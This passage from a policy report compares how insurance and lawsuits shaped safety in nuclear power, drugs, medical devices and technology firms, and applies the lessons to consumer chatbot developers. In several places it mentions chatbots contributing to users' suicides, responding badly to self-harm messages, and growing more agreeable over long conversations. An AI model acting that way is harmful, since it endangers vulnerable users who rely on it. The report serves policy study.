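Trout describes how nuclear insurers manage without a useful claims record. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the liability cover. It employs specialized engineers who regularly inspect plants, and it models how an accident could develop step by step. Because it has no competitor, it can share its recommendations without losing customers. Plant owners also have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that carries out its own inspections. After its warnings about one utility went unheeded, the institute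 gave them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Nobody can measure how many nuclear accidents these arrangements have prevented, because accidents are too rare and a federal agency also licenses and inspects the plants. Fear of that agency, or of another Three Mile Island, might have led operators to take much of the same care without any insurer.

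### Trout's proposal for AI developers

Trout argued in 2024 that Congress should adapt the nuclear system for developers of the most advanced AI models. The rules would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences," meaning events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the use of AI in something like a biological attack.

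For these events, Trout would make the developer's liability strict, exclusive and limited. Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only against the developer, not against a business that used its model, so insurers would not face several claims over the same event. A limit would keep premiums affordable, and insurers would know the most they could lose. Developers would have to insure this liability, which would turn an uncertain future loss into a yearly premium that even an overconfident company had to pay.

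The limit on liability is the most questionable part. Trout wanted it to be well above what a developer could pay, and suggested that raising it far beyond $200 billion would not make developers more careful. OpenAI and Alphabet are now both worth far more than $200 billion, so a limit of that size could reduce the liability they already face.

The proposal would also leave out most of the deaths that have led to lawsuits so far, because a single suicide is not a catastrophe under Trout's definition unless it revealed a failure that could easily have caused a catastrophe.

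### Trout's conditions for regulation by insurance

In December 2025, Trout, who by then worked for an AI insurer, argued more generally that insurance makes companies safer when two conditions hold. First, companies must already be taking too little care, for example because they can't pay for the harm they might cause, expect a government bailout, are racing competitors or have founders who underestimate the danger. Second, insurers must be able to correct this, which depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how much insurers compete with one another.

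Trout finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce accidents when the risk is a catastrophe that would hurt people other than a company's customers. It has less potential for small risks, and for accidents that hurt customers, because customers can stop buying a dangerous product. By this reasoning, insurance would be poorly suited to preventing the suicide of a ChatGPT user and better suited to preventing the killing of Suzanne Adams. But the distinction is less sharp for chatbots, because users seldom see their dangers.

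Trout does not expect the right kind of insurance to develop without government intervention. Trout prefers a law requiring only a few major developers to insure, and only against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, would provide the cover. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer they own, because they would then be inspecting themselves. Trout thinks a broad requirement for routine risks, which developers could meet with whatever cheap policy they found, would work less well.

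### How chatbots compare

The table sets consumer chatbots beside the other industries.

| Industry | What insurers can see | Claims to learn from | Compulsory cover | Effect on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | Age and type of tank | Over 1,000 leaks a year in Michigan before 1995 | Yes | Fewer leaks than under flat-price cover |
| Texas wells | Finances and safety record | Many | Yes, from 2002 | Fewer violations by small firms |
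| Cars | Driving record, but little daily driving | Very many | Yes, in most states | Possibly more deaths |
| Cyber | Questionnaires and some outside scans | Many, but often poorly explained | Generally no | Unclear |
| Nuclear | Regular inspections | Almost none | Yes | Impossible to measure |
| Consumer chatbots | Some procedures and test results | Few | Generally no | No evidence yet |

An insurer could check some chatbot precautions as easily as a tank wall, such as whether a developer verifies users' ages, has someone review messages flagged for self-harm, and releases new models to a small group first. It is much harder to check how a model behaves in the third month of a conversation with a lonely teenager, and the next model may behave differently. A tank maker can offer a 30-year warranty against rust, but no chatbot test stays valid for nearly that long. Insurers would therefore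 do better to base discounts mainly on procedures that continue from one model to the next.

Claims against chatbot developers are scarce. The large developer in the earlier example faces 15 a year, all about the same few models, while Michigan's insurers could compare thousands of separately owned stations. But chatbot developers, unlike tank owners, have a record of near misses in the messages their systems flag. An insurer that could see how often a chatbot responded badly to those messages would not have to wait for deaths to judge the risk, just as nuclear inspectors do not wait for a meltdown. The insurer would need access to very private conversations, or at least to statistics that an independent auditor had checked.

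An insurer also needs to have enough money at risk to justify the cost of inspections. This is a problem when policies exclude AI or pay only small amounts, and when a developer insures itself.

Compulsory insurance would matter most for small developers. On the example's figures, a start-up with a million users would pay about $64,000 a year for full cover. If its chatbot were ten times as dangerous, an insurer that could detect the difference would charge about $640,000, so removing the extra danger would save the start-up almost $580,000 a year. It would save nothing if the insurer could not detect the difference. The Texas results suggest that compulsory insurance would change little for a developer as rich as Google, except perhaps for the largest catastrophes.

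Chatbots would be harder to insure than any of the risks that economists have measured, because a bad update can cause many claims at once. Fuel tanks, for example, rust at different times. The nuclear industry shares very large losses among about 95 reactors, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers. If five of them had to provide the same $15 billion, each would owe up to $3 billion after an accident at any one of them. That would give them a strong reason to inspect each other's models, but inspections would require fierce competitors to show each other how their models fail. Sharing such information was easier for electric utilities because they mostly served different areas.

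## What lawsuits over drugs, devices and medical care changed

Medicine is the best-studied comparison for rare chatbot harms. A drug may badly injure one user in a thousand while relieving the pain of the rest, and the injury is often one that many people suffer without taking the drug, such as a heart attack. Like a large chatbot developer without liability insurance, most drug makers pay for harm from their own funds, according to *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014).

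Helland and colleagues collected 665 American drug trials from 1990 to 2009. Plaintiffs won money in about 41% of them, and the average award was $15.85 million. Juries awarded punitive damages in only 4% of the trials, but those damages averaged $43 million. From 2002 to 2008, litigation charges came to about 2.3% of drug sales.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug maker must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence from trials before it can sell a drug. Once the drug is on sale, the maker has 15 days to report any serious and unexpected side effect it learns of. Chatbot developers have no comparable duty to report suicides or psychotic episodes. From July 2027, California's companion chatbot law will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but those counts do not show how many people were injured.

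Drug trials work because the harms they look for are fairly common. In the earlier example, a chatbot with a billion users causes 100 deaths a year. At the world's average suicide rate of about nine per 100,000, some 90,000 of those users would die by suicide in a year anyway, and that number could vary by several hundred by chance. Neither a trial nor national death statistics could detect the extra 100, so evidence about chatbots has to come mainly from their conversations.

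Drug makers also have fewer ways to fix a product than chatbot developers do. A chemist usually can't remove a side effect from an existing drug, so American courts mostly ask whether the company warned doctors about it. A chatbot developer can change its product for every user overnight. Liability should therefore be more useful for chatbots than for drugs, because it can encourage more fixes.

### What Merck knew about Vioxx

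The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck designed it to relieve pain without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers such as naproxen can cause. Research that Merck had funded suggested that the drug also suppressed a substance that helps prevent blood clots.

In a trial called VIGOR, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. Merck learned the results in March 2000. As Merck had hoped, fewer people had serious stomach complications on Vioxx than on naproxen, 16 compared with 37. But 20 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

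Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which it said had protected people's hearts, as aspirin does. Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference, far more than aspirin does. But the difference was based on only 24 cases, so chance could have exaggerated it. Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote to colleagues that month that the heart problems were clearly there. The journal article that November counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. Merck later said the other three had happened after the cutoff date for the analysis.

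The FDA warned Merck in September 2001 that its promotion played down the heart findings. The two did not agree on new label wording until April 2002, partly because the agency could not yet order such a change.

Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004, because of a trial meant to show that the drug prevented colon polyps. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 people, and 46 of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, compared with 26 on the placebo. Because a placebo can't protect the heart, Merck could no longer explain the difference by saying, as it had earlier, that the comparison drug did. Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the existing trials in a *Lancet* paper that year and concluded that the danger had been apparent by the end of 2000.

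### What Merck paid

In August 2005, the first jury to decide a Vioxx case, in Texas, awarded Robert Ernst's family $24.4 million in actual damages and $229 million in punitive damages. An article in Spiked (2005) defending Merck objected that the FDA had reviewed all the available data and approved the drug. Helland and colleagues point out that a Texas cap on punitive damages limited the total to about $26 million. In 2008 an appeals court threw out the award for lack of evidence that Vioxx had caused Ernst's death.

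Merck won most of the trials that followed. On November 9, 2007, it agreed to set up a $4.85 billion fund for people who had suffered a heart attack or stroke while using the drug, according to *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*. About 47,000 groups of plaintiffs had sued, so if all had qualified, the average payment would have been about $100,000 before lawyers' fees.

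The trial results help explain why Merck could win so often and still pay so much. In the placebo trial, about 20 of the 46 clotting problems would not have happened without Vioxx. The chance that the drug had caused any particular one was therefore about 43%, too low to win in a civil court on that evidence alone. The chance was 80% on the VIGOR figures. The Texas Supreme Court ruled against another Vioxx family in 2011 because it required more than one study showing that the drug at least doubled the risk in circumstances like theirs.

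Instead of this all-or-nothing test, the settlement gave claimants points based on their injury, how long they had taken Vioxx, their age and their other risk factors, and the points determined the payment. A smoker with high blood pressure got less than a healthy person of the same age, but usually got something. A similar scheme for chatbots could pay families whose relative was already at high risk of suicide, although nobody has the trial data needed to set the points.

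David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck disputed his methods. Dividing the settlement fund by his estimates gives $35,000 to $55,000 per case. Graham told the Senate that 30–40% of those people had probably died. The low ends of his ranges give about 26,000 deaths. At $6 million per death, roughly the value that government agencies used at the time, the loss would be about $158 billion, more than 30 times the settlement.

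### Whether liability came early enough

Vioxx sales were about $2.5 billion in 2003, so the settlement fund cost Merck just under two years of sales. Withdrawing the drug at the end of 2000 would have cost it roughly $9 billion in revenue. A company that wanted a 10% yearly return would have valued the settlement, seven years away, at only $2.5 billion in 2000. Merck also paid more than $1 billion in legal costs and, from 2011, $950 million to end a government investigation of its marketing, on top of the cost of making and promoting the pills. But an executive in 2000 could not have known that Merck would have to pay for a settlement, lawyers or an investigation, and could reasonably have hoped that further trials would clear the drug.

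Patients first sued Merck over Vioxx in 2001, but no jury reached a verdict until 11 months after the company withdrew the drug. Little evidence suggests that the threat of damages changed Merck's decisions before results arrived from a placebo-controlled trial.

The threat of lawsuits may have mattered more after Merck withdrew Vioxx. Merck said it could have kept selling the drug with a stronger warning. In February 2005, a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, which would have helped some patients who had stomach problems but healthy hearts. Merck never brought it back. The threat of lawsuits over new sales is a plausible reason, though the drug's reputation had also collapsed.

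Withdrawing the drug also set off most of the lawsuits. Merck's shares lost about $27 billion in value that day because investors expected lost sales and claims. A company that suspects a danger may therefore be afraid to act on it. To avoid discouraging safety improvements, American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement as proof that the company was at fault earlier. California makes an exception for strict product liability, which the families in the San Francisco cases against OpenAI have pleaded. A developer there risks having a new safeguard shown to a jury as evidence that it could have added the safeguard sooner.

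Lawsuits revealed what Merck had known. Editors at the journal that published the VIGOR trial of Vioxx learned from litigation documents that the article had left out heart attacks, and they published an expression of concern in December 2005. The disclosure may have made other companies more careful about heart risks, but it came too late to protect people who had already taken Vioxx.

### Opioids

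Payments over opioid painkillers have been much larger than Merck's and even slower to arrive. Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin in 1996. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction and paid about $600 million, but it kept promoting the drug. Its owners, the Sackler family, took more than $10 billion out of the company over roughly the next decade, and Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

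In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected Purdue's first bankruptcy plan because it would have protected the Sackler family from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. A bankruptcy judge approved a new plan in November 2025. The family gives up the company and pays up to $6.5 billion over 15 years, and Purdue pays about $900 million. People who reject the deal can still sue the Sacklers. In the fall of 2026, judges were still working out how the Supreme Court's ruling affects other bankruptcies, according to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*.

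Other companies are still settling. Law360's *Walmart Pays $50M To End DOJ's Suit Over Opioid Crisis* reports that Walmart paid $50 million in August 2026 to end a federal lawsuit that was almost six years old. *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (PBS News, 2026) and *Texas part of $773M opioid settlement with Albertsons* (Davidson, 2026) report two more agreements from October. Companies have promised more than $50 billion in all. About 800,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2023, so the total is roughly $60,000 per death, although many of those deaths involved illegal heroin or fentanyl that none of these companies sold.

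Some of the opioid settlements changed how companies work. The three largest drug distributors agreed to feed their order data into a shared system that detects pharmacies buying suspicious amounts. A chatbot settlement could similarly require several developers to pool reports of dangerous conversations. Opioid prescribing had already peaked around 2012, years before companies agreed to most of the payments, so the payments can't have started the decline.

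Settlement money does not always help the people who were harmed. *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a dispute in Washington, D.C., over using the money for existing public responsibilities instead of new programs. How the money is spent does not affect deterrence, since the company pays the same amount either way.

Purdue's main change to OxyContin also shows how fixing one product can shift harm to another. In 2010 the company made the pills harder to crush and inject. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found that heroin deaths then rose faster in states where more people had been misusing OxyContin. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide could likewise lead some users to switch to one with weaker safeguards.

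### Bendectin and childhood vaccines

Lawsuits can also take a harmless product off the market. More than 30 million women took Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, between 1956 and 1983. About 3% of babies have a major birth defect, so even if the pill was harmless, some 900,000 of those pregnancies would have ended with an affected baby, and each of those families could have thought the pill was the cause.

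Studies found no measurable increase in birth defects from Bendectin, a morning sickness drug. The manufacturer won about two-thirds of its trials, including one that decided more than 1,100 claims at once, but it stopped selling the drug in 1983 because of the cost of litigation. Hospital admissions for severe morning sickness then doubled, while the rate of birth defects did not fall. American women could not buy Bendectin's combination of ingredients as a single approved pill again until 2013.

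The same mistake could happen with chatbots, because some of a billion users would die by suicide anyway. A transcript offers some protection, since it may show that the person only asked for help with a tax form. It helps less when the chatbot responded sensibly and the person still died, because a jury that knows the outcome will find warning signs in almost any conversation.

In the 1980s, parents sued vaccine makers over brain damage that they blamed on the whooping cough component of a combined childhood vaccine. Later research traced many such cases to a genetic form of epilepsy. By the end of 1984, two of the three companies distributing the vaccine nationally had stopped, and federal officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses. The remaining company, Lederle, charged $11.40 a dose in 1986 and set aside $8 of that for lawsuits.

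Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that pays for certain vaccine injuries without proof of fault. A tax on each dose finances the fund, and families must apply to it before they can sue. The law also required doctors to report serious reactions, which replaced some of the information that lawsuits might have produced. But the tax is the same for a safer vaccine as for a riskier one, so, like a flat insurance premium, it gives the manufacturer no reason to improve the product.

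These two cases don't show how often liability removes good products, because people remember them for being extreme. RAND's *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices* found that liability encouraged companies to invest in safer device designs but also led them to withdraw products that doctors generally considered beneficial. Rubin and Shepherd associate American states' limits on liability between 1981 and 2000 with 24,000 fewer non-traffic accidental deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs prevented deaths by making medicines and safety equipment cheaper. However, one of the reforms they studied was associated with more deaths, and states that limited lawsuits may have differed in other ways that affected accidents.

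### When suppliers stop selling

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied a case in which the cost of lawsuits over some products led companies to abandon other, useful products. Vitek, a small company, made jaw implants containing a few cents' worth of a DuPont polymer. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont because it had money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants also faced lawsuits. For firms like DuPont, medical implants were a tiny market with an unpredictable legal risk, so several stopped selling to any implant maker, including makers of heart valves and pacemakers.

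Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials abroad. That gap is hard to explain by implant makers' own fear of being sued or by patients' loss of confidence in implants, since both should have affected foreign firms too. The suppliers' own polymer research did not measurably decline.

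In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability unless they took part in designing or making an implant. Implant patents recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the loss from missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not subtract the injuries those devices might have caused.

They mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A start-up that builds a counseling chatbot on OpenAI's model is in much the same position as Vitek, and OpenAI is in DuPont's. If such a start-up brought OpenAI a small part of its revenue and a large part of its lawsuits, OpenAI could forbid counseling apps. Careful start-ups would then lose access along with careless ones. An exemption like the one in the 1998 law might prevent that, but it would fit a model developer badly, because the model's behavior causes the harm far more directly than a raw polymer does.

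This result is not typical of liability in general. Galasso and Luo cite an earlier study in which American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. They also cite their own finding that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), they examined devices targeted by mass lawsuits. New product introductions in those categories slowed at first and then recovered, while patenting was unaffected.

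### Safety patents after the CT accidents

A radiation scare had the opposite effect on research. In 2009, a Los Angeles hospital discovered that its CT scanner had given more than 200 patients about eight times the intended dose. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents and FDA clearances for radiation devices with those for other devices before and after the news. The scare led companies to develop more technology to reduce radiation and to bring more new products to market.

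The main change in this case was in how dangerous people thought the scanners were. Galasso and Luo (2020), in *Online Appendices*, show that press coverage jumped in 2010 and that the FDA began taking longer to approve radiation devices. Lawsuits also followed the accidents, but the study did not isolate the effect of the lawsuits. Because hospitals buy scanners and can compare the doses, they can put more pressure on a manufacturer than individual users can. Schools and employers have similar leverage when they choose a chatbot.

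### Drug makers' liability and doctors' prescriptions

Helland and colleagues studied how drug use changed when states altered drug makers' liability. They used insurance claims for 1,227 drugs from 1997 to 2007. During that time, six states capped punitive damages in product cases and two removed their caps, which let the researchers compare prescribing in those states with prescribing elsewhere.

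In states where doctors were fully exposed to lawsuits, they prescribed over 20% more of a risky drug when its maker was more exposed too, though one might expect them to prescribe less. This seems to happen because a patient's lawyer sues both the doctor and the drug company, then treats the doctor leniently in return for testimony that the company's warning was inadequate. The larger the possible award against the company, the better the deal the doctor gets. Consistent with this, doctors paid 13–14% more in medication cases when a cap protected the drug company.

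Prescriptions did not increase significantly in states that limited doctors' liability. The published version, Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2020), describes a decrease in those states. Neither version measured side effects, so more prescriptions could have meant more injuries, more relief from illness, or both.

The drug companies themselves appear not to have changed anything in response to one state's law, because they sell the same drug everywhere. Chatbot developers also tend to offer one model nationwide. A developer might not change its model over a verdict in a small state, but a clinic there that uses the chatbot could become less careful if it expected the developer to be held liable. California is large enough, and has enough of the lawsuits, that its courts could influence the model more.

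### Hospitals after caps on damages

The strongest statistical evidence that liability prevents injuries comes from hospitals. Five states (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases between 2003 and 2005. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in those states with hospitals in 26 states that had no caps. According to Nora Freeman Engstrom's review in Jotwell, preventable injuries, including objects left in patients after surgery and infections from tubes placed in large veins, rose by 10–15% in the states with caps.

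The increase is surprising because the financial threat to doctors was already weak. The Harvard researchers found that few negligently injured patients sue, and Engstrom notes that nearly all doctors have insurance, with premiums that seldom depend on their own claims. If liability can still reduce injuries under those conditions, a low claiming rate does not make it useless for chatbots. One explanation is that hospitals, rather than individual doctors, respond to the financial threat. Black told Relias Media that after a cap, hospitals may be less willing to invest in safety and doctors may attempt riskier procedures, which would raise injuries without anyone becoming careless.

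Injuries increased gradually over several years, so a study that stopped soon after the caps would have missed most of the effect. Deaths did not rise measurably. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, the published study by Zabinski and Black, limits its finding to certain nonfatal injuries. The data came from hospital bills, which omit many injuries, and something else could have changed in the five states at the same time.

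Other researchers have found smaller effects. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena concluded in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* that liability plays at most a modest role in the quality of care. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, funded by the Kentucky Hospital Association. They judged that caps on pain-and-suffering damages generally did not worsen patients' outcomes. Many of the studies behind that conclusion found no significant effect, and Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that this can mean the data were too imprecise to reveal one.

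### Patients who cannot sue

Doctors may also respond to liability by doing things that protect themselves but don't help the patient. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied this in the US military's health system, where active-duty patients treated on a base could not sue over negligent care, but their family members and active-duty patients treated by civilian doctors could. Some base hospitals closed during the period, which sent patients to civilian doctors for reasons unrelated to their health and made the comparison more convincing.

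Frakes and Gruber found that spending on hospital stays was 5% lower when patients could not sue, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*. Much of the difference came from fewer diagnostic tests, as one of them explained in *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. They found no measurable harm to the patients who received less care.

This can be consistent with the increase in hospital injuries that Zabinski and Black found. A doctor who fears a lawsuit can order an unnecessary scan, which leaves a record a jury can see, but can also count surgical sponges more carefully, which helps the patient. A chatbot developer's equivalent of the unnecessary scan might be a helpline number attached to every sad message. It costs almost nothing and looks good in a transcript, but users may learn to ignore it. Testing whether the model becomes more agreeable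 after a thousand messages would be harder to show a jury but probably more useful.

### Rare harms and frequent ones

The results on hospital injuries, prescriptions and diagnostic tests all concern frequent events. Suppose a rare harm kills 20 people a year in a state, and a cap on damages raises that by 10%. The cap would cause two extra deaths a year, but the total typically varies by four or five from year to year by chance alone. A study comparing a few states over a few years would probably not detect the increase, even if liability had the same proportional effect on rare deaths as on hospital injuries.

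Bendectin, the childhood vaccines and the jaw implants involved severe harms, real or alleged, to a small share of users. But researchers mostly know whether companies in those cases kept selling and inventing products, and they have no count of the injuries that liability prevented. Vioxx's heart attacks were rare enough for doctors to overlook in their own patients but common enough to show up in a trial of fewer than 3,000 people.

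Zabinski and Black could measure an effect because hospitals record thousands of mistakes that seldom kill anyone. If chatbot developers published yearly counts of dangerous replies in flagged conversations, researchers could similarly compare developers' counts before and after a major verdict.

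## What lawsuits against technology companies changed

Companies can change software faster than drugs, so lawsuits against technology companies should show sooner whether liability leads to fixes. To compare these lawsuits, it helps to know how long the company took to pay after the harm became known, how large the payment was relative to its revenue, what the company changed, and whether it made the change before or after the legal threat.

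### Snapchat's speed filter

Snapchat once had a filter that stamped the user's speed on a photo. In 2015 a driver in Georgia hit another car at about 107 mph. The next year, the injured man and his wife sued Snap, the app's maker, and said the driver had been trying to get a picture showing 100 mph. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car, which had reached 123 mph, hit a tree. One of them had opened Snapchat shortly before the crash, and the parents of two of them sued in *Lemmon v. Snap*.

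A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230 in 2020. A federal appeals court revived it in May 2021 because the parents blamed a filter Snap had designed rather than anything a user had posted. About six weeks later, Snap announced that it would remove the filter, which it said hardly anyone used.

Snap kept the filter for five years after the first suit, with a warning not to use the app while driving, although removing an unpopular filter costs almost nothing. Even a small expected liability should have been enough to make Snap remove it, but that liability was close to zero as long as Section 230 seemed to protect the company. The timing suggests that the appeals ruling led Snap to remove the filter, though safety campaigners had also pressed the company for years. No payment in the case is public.

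### The closure of Omegle

Omegle paired strangers for video chats. In 2014 it matched an 11-year-old girl, known in court as A.M., with a man who for three years coerced her into sending sexual images. She sued in 2021 for $22 million. A federal judge in Oregon let her design claims proceed in 2022, reasoning that Omegle could have avoided matching children with adults without reviewing what users said.

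A.M. and Omegle settled in November 2023, and Omegle closed for good. A.M.'s lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, said the closure was part of the settlement. A jury could have awarded A.M. only money. Omegle's founder, Leif K-Brooks, wrote that the stress and expense of the fight had become too much. Legal costs that would be trivial for Google can help to close a small business. The closure also ended many harmless conversations, and similar sites stayed open.

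### Tesla's Autopilot

The first known American death in a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, happened in 2016. In 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed McGee, who had kept his foot on the accelerator.

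In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, which left Tesla to pursue an appeal.

The $243 million is about 0.26% of Tesla's 2025 revenue. A verdict of that size would matter more to the chatbot developer in the earlier example, which pays nine claims a year at an average of $5 million. If one of the nine cost $243 million, the average would rise to about $31 million, well above the $22.2 million at which the $100 million fix pays for itself. But that average assumes such a verdict every year. One every ten years would raise the average to only $7.6 million.

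Tesla's main safety changes came from regulators. In December 2023, after a two-year federal investigation, it recalled about 2 million cars to add stronger alerts for inattentive drivers. In early 2026, it stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing after the state threatened to suspend its license to sell cars for 30 days. The verdict most clearly affected Tesla's legal strategy, since the company settled other crash suits within weeks.

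### One user against Meta and Google

Lawyers suing social media companies have copied the argument that worked in *Lemmon*. They blame compulsive use and mental illness among young people on endless feeds, notifications and autoplay rather than on what other users post. The first of these injury cases to reach a jury was tried as a bellwether, a test case that indicates how similar cases may fare. About 2,000 others were pending.

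The plaintiff, K.G.M., was a 20-year-old Californian who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She said the apps had led to depression and a distorted view of her body. Meta and Google pointed to medical records that described abuse at home, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause. The jury still found for her in March 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The jurors applied the "substantial factor" test that California juries would also use in the chatbot cases, so the verdict is encouraging for families whose relatives were already unwell when they began talking to a chatbot.

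Her lawyers had sought $1 billion. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) puts Meta's part of the punitive damages at $2.1 million. Meta's total share was $4.2 million, about 11 minutes of its revenue. Even if all 2,000 waiting plaintiffs won the same amount from Meta, the total would be $8.4 billion, or about 4% of one year's revenue.

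### New Mexico

A day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how well it protected children from sexual predators. The state's consumer law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the award implies at least 75,000 violations. In a second phase, a judge considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety. Tech Policy Press reported in August that the court had ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce the harm to young people.

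A separate New Mexico case over Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, shows how fast such penalties can grow. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a jury found 43 million violations of the state's unfair practices law. The initial award was about $220 billion. In October, Judge Francis Mathew cut it to $25 billion, about $580 per violation, with 15% annual interest until Meta pays.

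### The settlement with the states

In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, over harm to young users and the collection of children's data. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that they sought roughly $200 billion. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely or impossible, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Meta settled in the second week without admitting wrongdoing.

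Meta's main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Courts can enforce the main agreement's terms, which apply to Facebook and Instagram users aged 13 to 17.

| Subject | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Stop access after two hours across both apps, not counting messages or videos of at least 22 minutes |
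| Night | Block access from midnight to 6 a.m.; send no push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| School hours | Mute most notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays during the school year |
| Long sessions | Interrupt use at 60 and 90 minutes a day, and show a notice after 15 minutes without a break |
| Feed | Offer a chronological feed and a way to turn off autoplay |
| Comparison with others | Hide like counts and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |
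| Age checks | Estimate every user's age within a year, and meet limits on how many teenagers it mistakes for adults |
| Checking | Give an independent auditor access to data, systems and staff for five years |

Parents can relax the time limits. Most terms last ten years, but the daily limit and night block expire after five unless Meta's rivals adopt similar rules.

PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, added up the payment schedules. Meta owes ten guaranteed installments of about $1.17 billion, the first within 30 days and the rest each January from 2027. It also owes $75 million for the states' costs and $459 million for their Cambridge Analytica claims. Meta owes a further $5.02 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent limits on teenagers and the most profitable of them takes on comparable payments. In that case, Meta must also cut the daily limit to one hour per app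 and block access from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

The table compares each sum with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

| Outcome | Meta's payment | Share of one year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. verdict | $4.2 million | 0.002% |
| New Mexico child safety verdict | $375 million | 0.19% |
| New Mexico nuisance fund | $567 million | 0.28% |
| Texas settlement | Over $1 billion | At least 0.5% |
| Settlement with the other states, guaranteed part | $12.1 billion | 6.0% |
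| The same settlement, if rivals join | $17.1 billion | 8.5% |
| New Mexico privacy penalty | $25 billion | 12.4% |

Spreading the payments over ten years makes the settlement cheaper for Meta. At a 10% yearly return, the guaranteed installments were worth about $8.3 billion on the day of the deal, and each one is less than 0.6% of Meta's yearly revenue. A $9.89 billion charge cut the company's third-quarter operating profit from about $22.9 billion to $13 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that the shares still rose by as much as 7%. Investors had known about the settlement for two months, so the rise mostly reflects other news, but they plainly did not think the payments threatened the business.

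Total revenue may be the wrong comparison, though, because most of it doesn't come from American teenagers. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues estimated in *PLOS ONE* that Instagram earned about $4 billion from American users aged 13 to 17 in 2022. A yearly installment of $1.17 billion is almost 30% of that, enough for a manager to question whether keeping teenagers online for a third hour is worth it.

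Families and schools can still sue. In May, Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with a Kentucky school district shortly before trial. About 1,200 other districts have filed cases, and Claims Journal quotes an estimate that the companies' theoretical liability to schools is almost $400 billion. Insurers may pay little of this, since a Delaware judge has ruled that insurers do not have to pay for Meta's defense.

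### Whether the changes came first

| Case | Harm first known | Payment | Main change | What came before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | 2015 | Not public | Speed filter removed, 2021 | A lost appeal over Section 230 |
| Omegle | 2014 | Not public | Site closed, 2023 | A lost motion to dismiss, then a settlement |
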